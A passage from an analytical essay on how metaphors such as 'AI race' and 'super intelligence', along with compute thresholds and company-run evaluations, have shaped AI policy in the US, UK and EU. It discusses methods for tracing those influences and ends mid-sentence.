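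Vocabulary appears to matter less than the argument an article makes. Readers of Hou and colleagues' articles responded to an argument about danger but hardly at all to words like "think". This fits what Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors. If the pattern holds, newspapers that replace "the model thinks" with "the model computes" will probably change few readers' opinions, at least in the short run. They might change more by reporting who pays for the power lines.

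That conclusion depends heavily on one good experiment. Even its plain versions called the technology "artificial intelligence", and its participants had presumably spent years hearing that AI thinks. None of these studies compares "superintelligence", "alignment" or "AI race" with a plainer term, although groups such as FrameWorks and Seismic test messages about AI for practical use. "Race" may well work more like an argument than a word, because it implies a rival, a finishing line and a reason to hurry.

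### Hardly anyone has measured narrowing

Almost all the outcomes measured so far are ratings or choices from a list, which can't show whether framing narrows debate. To detect narrowing, researchers have to let people answer in their own words and measure how varied the answers are.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether short stories could help people foresee what might go wrong with products such as stress monitors and mental health chatbots. The stories showed patients and doctors using the products. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Among people who had read no stories, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being. People who had read the stories named a wider range of harms.

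They measured the range with entropy, which is low when answers cluster and high when they spread out:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers of each type, and the sum runs over all the types. H is 0 if everyone names the same type of harm and about 4.1 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17 types. H was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with them, and 3.70 when people also took part in discussions with AI agents. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same variety, which is about five without stories, eight with stories and 13 when discussion was added.

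This shows that reading can widen the range of options people consider, and that researchers can measure the change. It doesn't show that company language narrows that range. To test that, a researcher could give one group an article about the AI race and another group a plain version, then ask everyone to name one thing the government should do. Suppose the plain group's answers are split evenly between safety tests, research funding, electricity prices and an international agreement. H is then 2, equivalent to four equally common options. If 85% of the race group name research funding and 5% name each of the others, H is about 0.85, equivalent to fewer than two.

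Battiston and colleagues came closest to testing whether framing narrows political debate about AI, and their results were mixed. The pessimistic statement made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, so it may have concentrated their arguments on one subject. But when people could choose any number of policies from a list of nine, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, which looks more like widening. The written arguments are better evidence, because a list can prompt its own answers. The language model sorted those arguments into eight types, including security risks and mistrust of AI companies, before the researchers merged them into four. Calculating the entropy of the eight types for each group would show whether any of the statements narrowed the debate.

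## How to trace a frame into policy

Relatively few people write a government's AI policy, and researchers cannot randomly assign presidents to hear AI development described as a race. So to find out whether a phrase changed a policy, they study one case closely. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means testing a causal claim by checking the sequence of events, the documents and the rival explanations.

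### Process tracing

Suppose a company starts calling its data centres "AI factories" in March. In June, a state legislature passes a bill that gives "AI factories" the tax relief it already gives to ordinary factories. A critic says the metaphor won the company its tax relief. A researcher can check this in four steps:

1. Date the phrase. If legislators were already talking about AI factories in January, the company didn't give them the idea.
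2. Look for it in drafts, speeches and letters. If an April draft gave data centres nothing and a May draft gave relief to "AI factories", the wording and the content changed together.
3. Ask what would have happened without it. If the April draft already gave data centres the same relief under their old name, the metaphor changed only the label.
4. Weigh rival causes. The company may have donated to legislators' campaigns, a neighbouring state may have offered the same relief, or a car plant may have just closed.

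The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two tests that help with the last step. A claim has to pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. The hoop test here is whether the company used the phrase before the legislators did. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as an email in which a drafter asks to replace "data centre" with "AI factory" so that the relief will apply.

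Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should count:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the phrase mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not)

Suppose the researcher starts with a 25% probability that the phrase mattered, then finds it in the bill. She would expect to find it there 90% of the time if it mattered and 60% of the time if it didn't, because legislators pick up fashionable words anyway, so the probability rises only to 33%. If she then finds the email, which she would expect 20% of the time if the phrase mattered and 1% of the time if it didn't, the probability rises to 91%. If she searches and finds no email, it falls only to 29%, because most such emails never reach an archive. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a shared phrase as proof.

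Phrases that regulators share with AI developers are easy to find, but they aren't enough to show that the regulators copied them. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven frameworks that cover AI agents, most of them official, with the documentation of six developers. Britain's data protection regulator describes systems that "plan, reason, take actions and learn", and Google describes systems that "set goals, plan, and execute tasks". Yet Osmond and Jego's main complaint is that official definitions differ from the developers' own. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, which Google's definition doesn't require. If regulators had simply copied developers, there would be fewer such differences.

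### Five stages at which a metaphor can act

A metaphor can influence policy long before anyone drafts a bill. In *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes five stages.

| Stage | What a metaphor can affect | Maas's example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | What engineers and investors support | Calling electric cars "a computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
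| Study of impacts | Which experts take up the subject | Comparing software with legal texts drew lawyers into studying code |
| Agenda | Whether officials care about an issue | Campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers gained from stressing gruesome injuries, and the campaign against "killer robots" gained less |
| Policymaking | Which remedies seem natural | Early debates on nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified crops |
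| Laws and courts | Which existing rules apply | A chatbot that resembles a search engine may escape liability for what it writes |

Maas summarises other people's research for most of these examples and doesn't test rival causes for each. He also thinks metaphors have limited power, noting that in the original crime experiment most people favoured enforcement even after reading crime described as a virus.

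One of Maas's cases comes from internet policy. For over a decade, the American military described computer networks as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how lawyers applied international law to attacks on computers. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises him as saying that the term "helped justify" the new command, which is a weaker claim because people can justify a decision after they have made it.

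The sequence fits Maas's account. The military listed cyberspace among its domains in its 2004 strategy, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009. But in 2008 an infected flash drive had carried a spying program into the military's classified networks, which would have alarmed generals even if they had never called cyberspace a domain. The breach probably explains the timing better than the metaphor. The metaphor may explain why the response was military, since people expect armed forces to fight in a domain but technicians to repair a network. A researcher could test this by checking whether countries that suffered similar breaches but spoke of "information security" put soldiers or civilians in charge of the response.

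### Companies as "super policy entrepreneurs"

*Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) explains why large technology companies might be unusually good at getting their frames adopted. It builds on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when three separate streams meet: a problem people worry about, a workable proposal, and a favourable political mood. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who bring these streams together. A typical one is a campaigner who has had a proposal ready for years and waits for a scandal that makes it relevant.

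Khanal and colleagues add a fourth stream, technology, which a few large companies mostly control. They call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can act in all the streams at once. A company can release a product that creates a new problem, pay for research on it, propose the standard that would solve it, and lobby for that standard. In this account, the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention and gave the companies their chance to shape policy.

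This describes the companies' resources well, but resources don't guarantee success. If a researcher counts every meeting and submission as influence, companies will seem influential even when they lose. Testing the theory requires cases that could have gone against it, and recent American and British policy has several.

### The race with China

The race frame looks like the critics' strongest example, because American officials use it constantly and companies benefit from it. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (OpenAI, 2025). It cited this rivalry to argue for relief from state AI laws, changes to export controls, permission to train models on copyrighted work, new infrastructure and faster adoption of AI by the government. On 23 July, the White House published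 its plan under the title *Winning the Race*. In the opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, the White House wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it as it won the space race.

But OpenAI had begun its submission by quoting President Trump. Seven weeks earlier, he had signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The frame is also much older. Trump had issued an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and fear of Japanese computing helped win support for a billion-dollar American programme in the 1980s. The claim that OpenAI gave the government this frame therefore fails the hoop test. The company seems more likely to have used the president's language to make its requests attractive to him.

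OpenAI could still have influenced the plan's content by attaching its proposals to a frame that officials already liked. Researchers can check this because the government released the submissions, as the White House announced in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Just Security reports that Anthropic, Google, think tanks and civil liberties advocates all contributed. For each action in the plan, a researcher could find out who proposed it and whether anyone with no commercial interest also proposed it. The plan itself is unlikely to credit anyone, since OpenAI's cover page allowed the government to reuse its text "without attribution".

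Better evidence that the frame affected a decision comes from 21 May 2026, when Trump declined to sign an order that would have given the government early access to advanced models. He explained that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version. It gave the government up to 30 days of access before a developer could share a model with other trusted partners, down from up to 90, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

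Decision-makers rarely cite a frame as their reason and then change the text in that direction, so a case like this is valuable evidence. It isn't conclusive, because a president who simply wanted to please technology companies would also have found it convenient to mention China. BGR adds that some industry officials had pushed for a limit of 14 days, so lobbying could also explain the cut. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. This does nothing to speed up the race with China, but it fits an effort to make the order friendlier to business, which is how Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the result. The race frame probably influenced the decision, but how much it added to the lobbying is unclear. Messages between officials and companies in the 12 days between the two versions might settle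 the question.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump combined the language of a race with a new name for AI in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use the "much more accurate term". In the same speech he rejected calls for international supervision of AI, according to *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026). A week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name.

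The record suggests that Trump's interest in renaming AI came from his own dislike of the word "artificial" rather than from the companies, although they had been talking about superintelligence for years. At a summit in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the word and asked for a new name, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He had no replacement in mind, though he called the technology "pure genius", according to PC Gamer. These remarks support Merchant's guess that he disliked the sound of the old name. In 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". If he had adopted the companies' concept, he would hardly have offered "superior"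 as an alternative.

He also didn't adopt their meaning. In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever existing law defines as AI, not only systems that outdo people. That includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals set by people, such as a spam filter. The shared word is therefore poor evidence of company influence.

Even so, the name could affect policy by confusing the debate. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Meanwhile, *Trump's superintelligence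 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House has launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence may think the ban would cover a homework helper their child entered in the competition.

That would be strategic polysemy, even if nobody planned it. However, Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump's complaint in 2025 shows he wanted a new name well before the latest calls, though they may have influenced when he acted.

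So far, the order has mostly changed labels. It exempts old rules, contracts and grants. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new name to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the existing legal language. Giella found both terms on agencies' websites in December, even though Trump had used "the enemy" to describe people who still said "artificial intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use the new one only for systems at or near actual superintelligence.

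The name could matter more if Congress wrote it into law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Maas points out that judges in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A company might then argue that a law on "super intelligence" doesn't apply to its scheduling software because the software isn't super intelligent.

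### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. On 14 February, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images. On 3 June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

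In the American case, there are close parallels between what a company asked for and what the government announced.

| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | The Commerce Department's description of CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| A "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government for AI companies | "Industry's primary point of contact" within the government |
| Partnership on a "purely voluntary" basis | Voluntary agreements with developers |
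| Tests of foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" | Assessments of backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems |

OpenAI had suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" for this purpose. The centre soon did some of the work OpenAI had described. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

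This is much stronger evidence than a single shared word. The proposal came first, it named the same institute, and several of the functions it recommended reappeared within three months. But the old institute had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so part of the design already existed. "Malign influence" is also a stock phrase in American national security. If several of the 10,000 other submissions recommended the same functions, OpenAI's would look less important. OpenAI also did not get what it probably wanted most, protection from state laws for companies that took part, which its footnote conceded would require an act of Congress. The evidence points to some company influence on the centre's functions but does not establish that OpenAI was decisive.

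No comparable document links a company to the British decision. Three days before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. So a wish to please Washington is at least as plausible a cause as company language.

The British institute's work has changed less than its name suggests. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still covers tests of alignment. The clearest loss is its work on bias, which ministers dropped while talking about security and growth. The episode therefore doesn't show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from subjects such as bias, though experiments on readers can't rule that out.

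### Pacing and "regulatory capture"

The dispute about whether to slow down shows that AI companies don't always favour the same frame. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

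In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. His title is so close to the employees' that coincidence is unlikely. Theirs was published first, so the phrase apparently passed from staff to management.

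"Pace" is a metaphor from running. A runner who paces herself still hopes to win, so the word makes slower development sound compatible with the race and stopping sound like dropping out. Amodei opposes a general pause, which Sanders and Casar want.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control. It frames the large companies' self-interest as the problem and rejecting the plan as the remedy. It also contains a factual claim that people can check, and whether Sacks is right depends largely on which companies the law covers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million, so a plan that applied to both would protect the large company. If the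 plan applied only to the largest laboratories, they would bear the whole cost, and the wait would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

The pacing frame has persuaded several chief executives but has not yet led to a federal law. On 29 September, after that month's appeal, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

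The heads of leading companies publicly asked for a slowdown, and the president offered them self-regulation, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of super policy entrepreneurs. Some of the companies may have really wanted self-regulation, but a critic who argues this needs evidence, such as private lobbying by those companies against rules they publicly supported. Without such evidence, either a strict law or a weak accord could be taken as proof of the companies' influence, and no outcome could count against the theory.

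### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters faced a choice like the one between the two invented news stories about a county's data centre. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in ten states. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

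Companies and the federal government had both backed data centre construction. OpenAI's 2025 submission presented new infrastructure as a way to compete with China. Trump signed an order to speed up permits on the day the White House published *Winning the Race*, and he supported more data centres again in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). If industry frames generally prevailed, at least a fair number of these towns should have approved construction. The result is strong evidence that industry frames do not generally prevail.

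It is weaker evidence about how often the industry wins. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised, so these 41 places are not typical. If local boards had approved 400 other sites that year without a vote, the industry would have won about nine times out of ten. To measure how often it wins overall, a researcher would need a list of every proposed data centre, showing the outcome and how the decision was made.

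The votes also don't prove that the opponents' frame persuaded people. A household that expects to pay $20 more a month for electricity has a reason to vote no, whatever anyone calls the project. To separate the effect of the frame from the effect of higher bills, a researcher could compare towns where residents faced similar costs but campaigners stressed different things. If towns with leaflets about bills voted much like towns with leaflets about noise, the wording probably made little difference. The researcher should also check whether the companies' local campaigns mentioned China at all. They may have talked about jobs and tax revenue instead, in which case the votes hardly tested the race frame.

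The contrast with federal policy likely arose because different people were deciding. Federal officials are responsible for national security, while a town's residents pay its electricity bills. The race frame may therefore work well in Washington but badly among people who live near the substation. If so, national documents alone are not enough to judge the influence of company language.

Even where the industry lost, debate may have been narrow. In a ballot measure, voters accept or reject a restriction on building. They usually can't choose to let a company build on the condition that it pays for its own power lines or gives the local hospital some computing time. Minutes of council meetings from before the measures took shape would show whether anyone had proposed such conditions. A researcher could then check whether those proposals disappeared once the campaigns began.

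## How to trace a metric into law

A metric is easier to follow into policy than a metaphor, because the number has to appear in the statute. Drink-driving laws, for example, are meant to keep impaired drivers off the road. Police can't measure impairment precisely at the roadside, but blood alcohol is easy to measure and roughly tracks impairment, so legislators made it an offence to exceed a limit. Someone just over the limit is guilty even if they drive well. Many countries also let the police prosecute a driver who is under the limit but plainly unfit to drive.

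Some AI laws regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers already count the arithmetic operations they need to train a model, because operations cost money. Lawmakers treat that count as a proxy for what the model will be able to do. They write a threshold into a definition and impose duties on any developer whose model exceeds it.

### Thresholds for computing power

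The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

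For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the count:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An engineer can estimate the computation needed to train a model months before the model exists, using the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have new duties.

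California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a short report with each release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

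| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵, as a presumption | 10²⁶, as a definition | 10²⁶, as a definition |
| Other route into the law | The Commission can designate a model | None | None |
| Harm in question | Effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Same as California |
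| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly official advice | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's instructions for revising its definitions suggest why computing power appeals to lawmakers. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. The instructions are for future revisions, so they don't show why anyone first chose 10²⁶. Still, computing power does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, since only the developer has the full records. A benchmark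 score would be worse, because nobody knows it until the model exists, and a company that wanted to avoid the law could train its model to score badly.

The American threshold can be traced to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". California's definition repeats that phrase word for word, so the state almost certainly copied it from the order. The shared wording doesn't show who suggested the figure to the White House. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among those who have recommended it, but one executive's recommendation is weak evidence that the industry chose the number.

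Outside pressure on the clauses around the number is better documented. The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that the bill became narrower "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits, and excluded models below the computing threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

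Tracing only the threshold would miss other changes to New York's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and both use 10²⁶. But the amendments removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

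### What a threshold misses

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation notes that their efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the computing needed to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations would fall to

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/16)

after t months. It would reach 10²⁵ after about 53 months, or nearly four and a half years. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations and have no duties under either state's law.

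As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers cross the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt efficient ones that match the leading models, so no single number can exclude the first group and still cover the second.

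Leaving the threshold unchanged also has a drawback. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If 40 models qualified, that would be less than one person per model. Under the Act, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but as of April it had not committed to doing so. The EU kept the threshold at 10²⁵ when it amended the Act in 2026. In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027.

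A count of training operations also leaves out anything that makes a model more useful after training. For example, the Center for AI Safety gave AI agents professional software for their freelance projects, which would add nothing to the count. European law partly allows for such additions, because the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its criteria include the number of users, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can also try to show that the model isn't especially capable, but bears the burden of proof.

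The American definitions have no such flexibility. New York's first version covered models made by distillation, but the March amendments removed that clause. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and a company can use it to get some of a frontier model's ability with much less computing.

How people use a model doesn't affect the count either. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on large models, objecting partly that it didn't account for whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed the present law, which has the same gap. He may have accepted it because this law imposes lighter duties.

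The state laws also don't cover harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in a year, one at a time. The total exceeds 50, but the deaths don't arise from a single incident or involve any conduct the laws list, such as helping to make weapons, committing crimes without supervision or escaping human control.

California's computing threshold determines which developers have duties, and a separate clause determines which dangers they have to consider. The state could therefore keep its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and define harm more broadly. European law also counts training operations, but its definition of systemic risk, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A critic who thinks a law is too narrow should check whether the threshold or the definition of harm is responsible.

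### Company tests as governance

A count of operations can't show whether a model is safe, so lawmakers also rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026, Yale Journal of Law & Technology) argues that people now treat these tests as if they were standards. A standard, as the paper uses the term, is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. Manufacturers, engineers and safety groups might spend years agreeing how much force a child's car seat must withstand, and a crash test would then check a seat against that figure. According to Abdu and Jacobs, in AI the test comes first and replaces the agreement.

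Critics object that the companies that build AI systems also help design the tests, advertise the results, and offer them to lawmakers as evidence for or against regulation. A company that publishes a test for bias starts to look like an authority on bias, at the expense of people who have spent their careers on civil rights. A company can also pick the tests that suit it, because many are available and there is little agreement about which to use.

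Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on public statements. OpenAI claims on its safety page to be "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI tests, describes benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". The American and British AI institutes, both since renamed, put evaluations at the centre of their missions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with aircraft and cars, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs interpret his testimony as a case for delaying regulation.

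That interpretation seems strained. In the passage they quote, Amodei wants the money so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which assumes there will be one. In November 2026 he also called for mandatory outside testing. More generally, these statements show how companies and officials talk about evaluations, but not that a regulator reached a decision because of a company's test.

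The state laws are better evidence for the argument. In California, a large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses its own models against them and publishes a summary. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The model card that companies already publish with a new model satisfies the reporting rule. Legislators acknowledged that they were building on company practice, writing into the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice.

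It is less clear whether this is a victory for the companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability". The company still writes the test, but it can't legally make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The $1 million penalty is small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A developer can also protect itself by writing a plan too vague to break easily.

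In Europe, a company that wants high evaluation scores to show its customers may want low ones to show the European Commission. Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk by presenting evidence of what a model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A researcher could compare what a company tells its customers with what it submits to the Commission. Since August, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so it doesn't have to accept either account.

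Abdu and Jacobs want lawmakers to agree on standards with experts in the harms and the people affected, and then design tests for those standards. They concede that testing would still be political, and that companies have had an outsized role in making ordinary standards too.

### Rules that need no score

A rule needs something that can be checked. "Don't release dangerous models" is a sound principle, but a company can't tell in advance whether it has complied, and a judge would have to decide what "dangerous" means after the damage was done. Metrics can also make products safer when an independent body controls them. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of American road safety. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and the agency that grew out of it tested cars and enforced standards. The agency later estimated that safety improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and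 2012.

Car safety measures have also become broader. "Crashworthiness" at first meant protecting the people inside the car, and European regulators later extended it to pedestrians and cyclists. A metric doesn't have to narrow a law's purpose if somebody has the authority and motive to revise it.

Large parts of the AI Act use no capability score. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, summarises the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or has a listed use, such as hiring or policing. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it was trained on a laptop. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations isn't high-risk if people only use it to write poems, although its developer still has the duties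 that come with systemic risk.

However, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules based on use, to December 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2028 for products. This was partly because European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards. The rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations are already enforceable. Someone whom a hiring program rejects unfairly can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules, but the Commission can already fine the program's supplier if it also makes a model above that threshold and neglects the duties for such models.

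The rules for large models may be ahead because the EU accepted a quicker substitute for standards, not because lawmakers favor rules with a number in them. These rules have no official standards either, and the Commission hadn't even requested any by October. It points providers to a code of practice instead. The delay in standards is also a problem for Abdu and Jacobs, because the careful agreement they want takes years and companies' own tests are available in the meantime.

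Classifying systems by use doesn't satisfy every critic. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that regulation based on risk can leave open which values are at risk. They would give more of the regulating to agencies that already know a field, so that a labour regulator would judge a hiring program by what fair hiring requires. Their examples come from the Biden White House, where Mulligan helped run technology policy, so she is defending an approach she had a part in. They recognise that the approach depends on agencies having enough technical staff.

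In Europe, the computing threshold narrows only one part of the law, and even there the Commission can go beyond it. In California and New York, it determines the reach of the whole frontier law, but that is only one law among many. New York's law adds to the duties under other laws rather than replacing them, so a company whose model falls below 10²⁶ still has to obey the rules on discrimination and consumer protection. Options such as independent audits disappeared from the two state laws for reasons other than a metric. In California, at least, legislators gave them up to satisfy opponents.

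The threshold could matter much more if Congress overrode state AI laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026, according to Cooley. If Congress replaced those laws only with duties for models above a certain number of operations, that number would determine which systems American AI law covered. A small program that ranks job applicants would be left to ordinary discrimination law.

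## How to choose other words and measures

People who write articles, tenders or research summaries need alternatives when they find a word misleading or a score too narrow. Critics have published lists of replacement words, campaigners have tested replacement messages, and a few researchers have designed tests based on what people want from AI. Much of this is useful, though some of the replacements are as misleading as the originals.

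### One announcement in three vocabularies

Suppose a city's housing department publishes this:

> Meet Clara, our new AI agent for repairs. Clara understands tenants' requests, reasons about which are urgent and decides who gets a visit first. She scored 94% on our benchmark and rarely hallucinates.

One list of substitutes comes from Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They want writers to describe software by its function and to make people the ones who act. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation", a chatbot becomes a "conversation simulator", and an AI agent becomes a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". In their vocabulary, the announcement might read:

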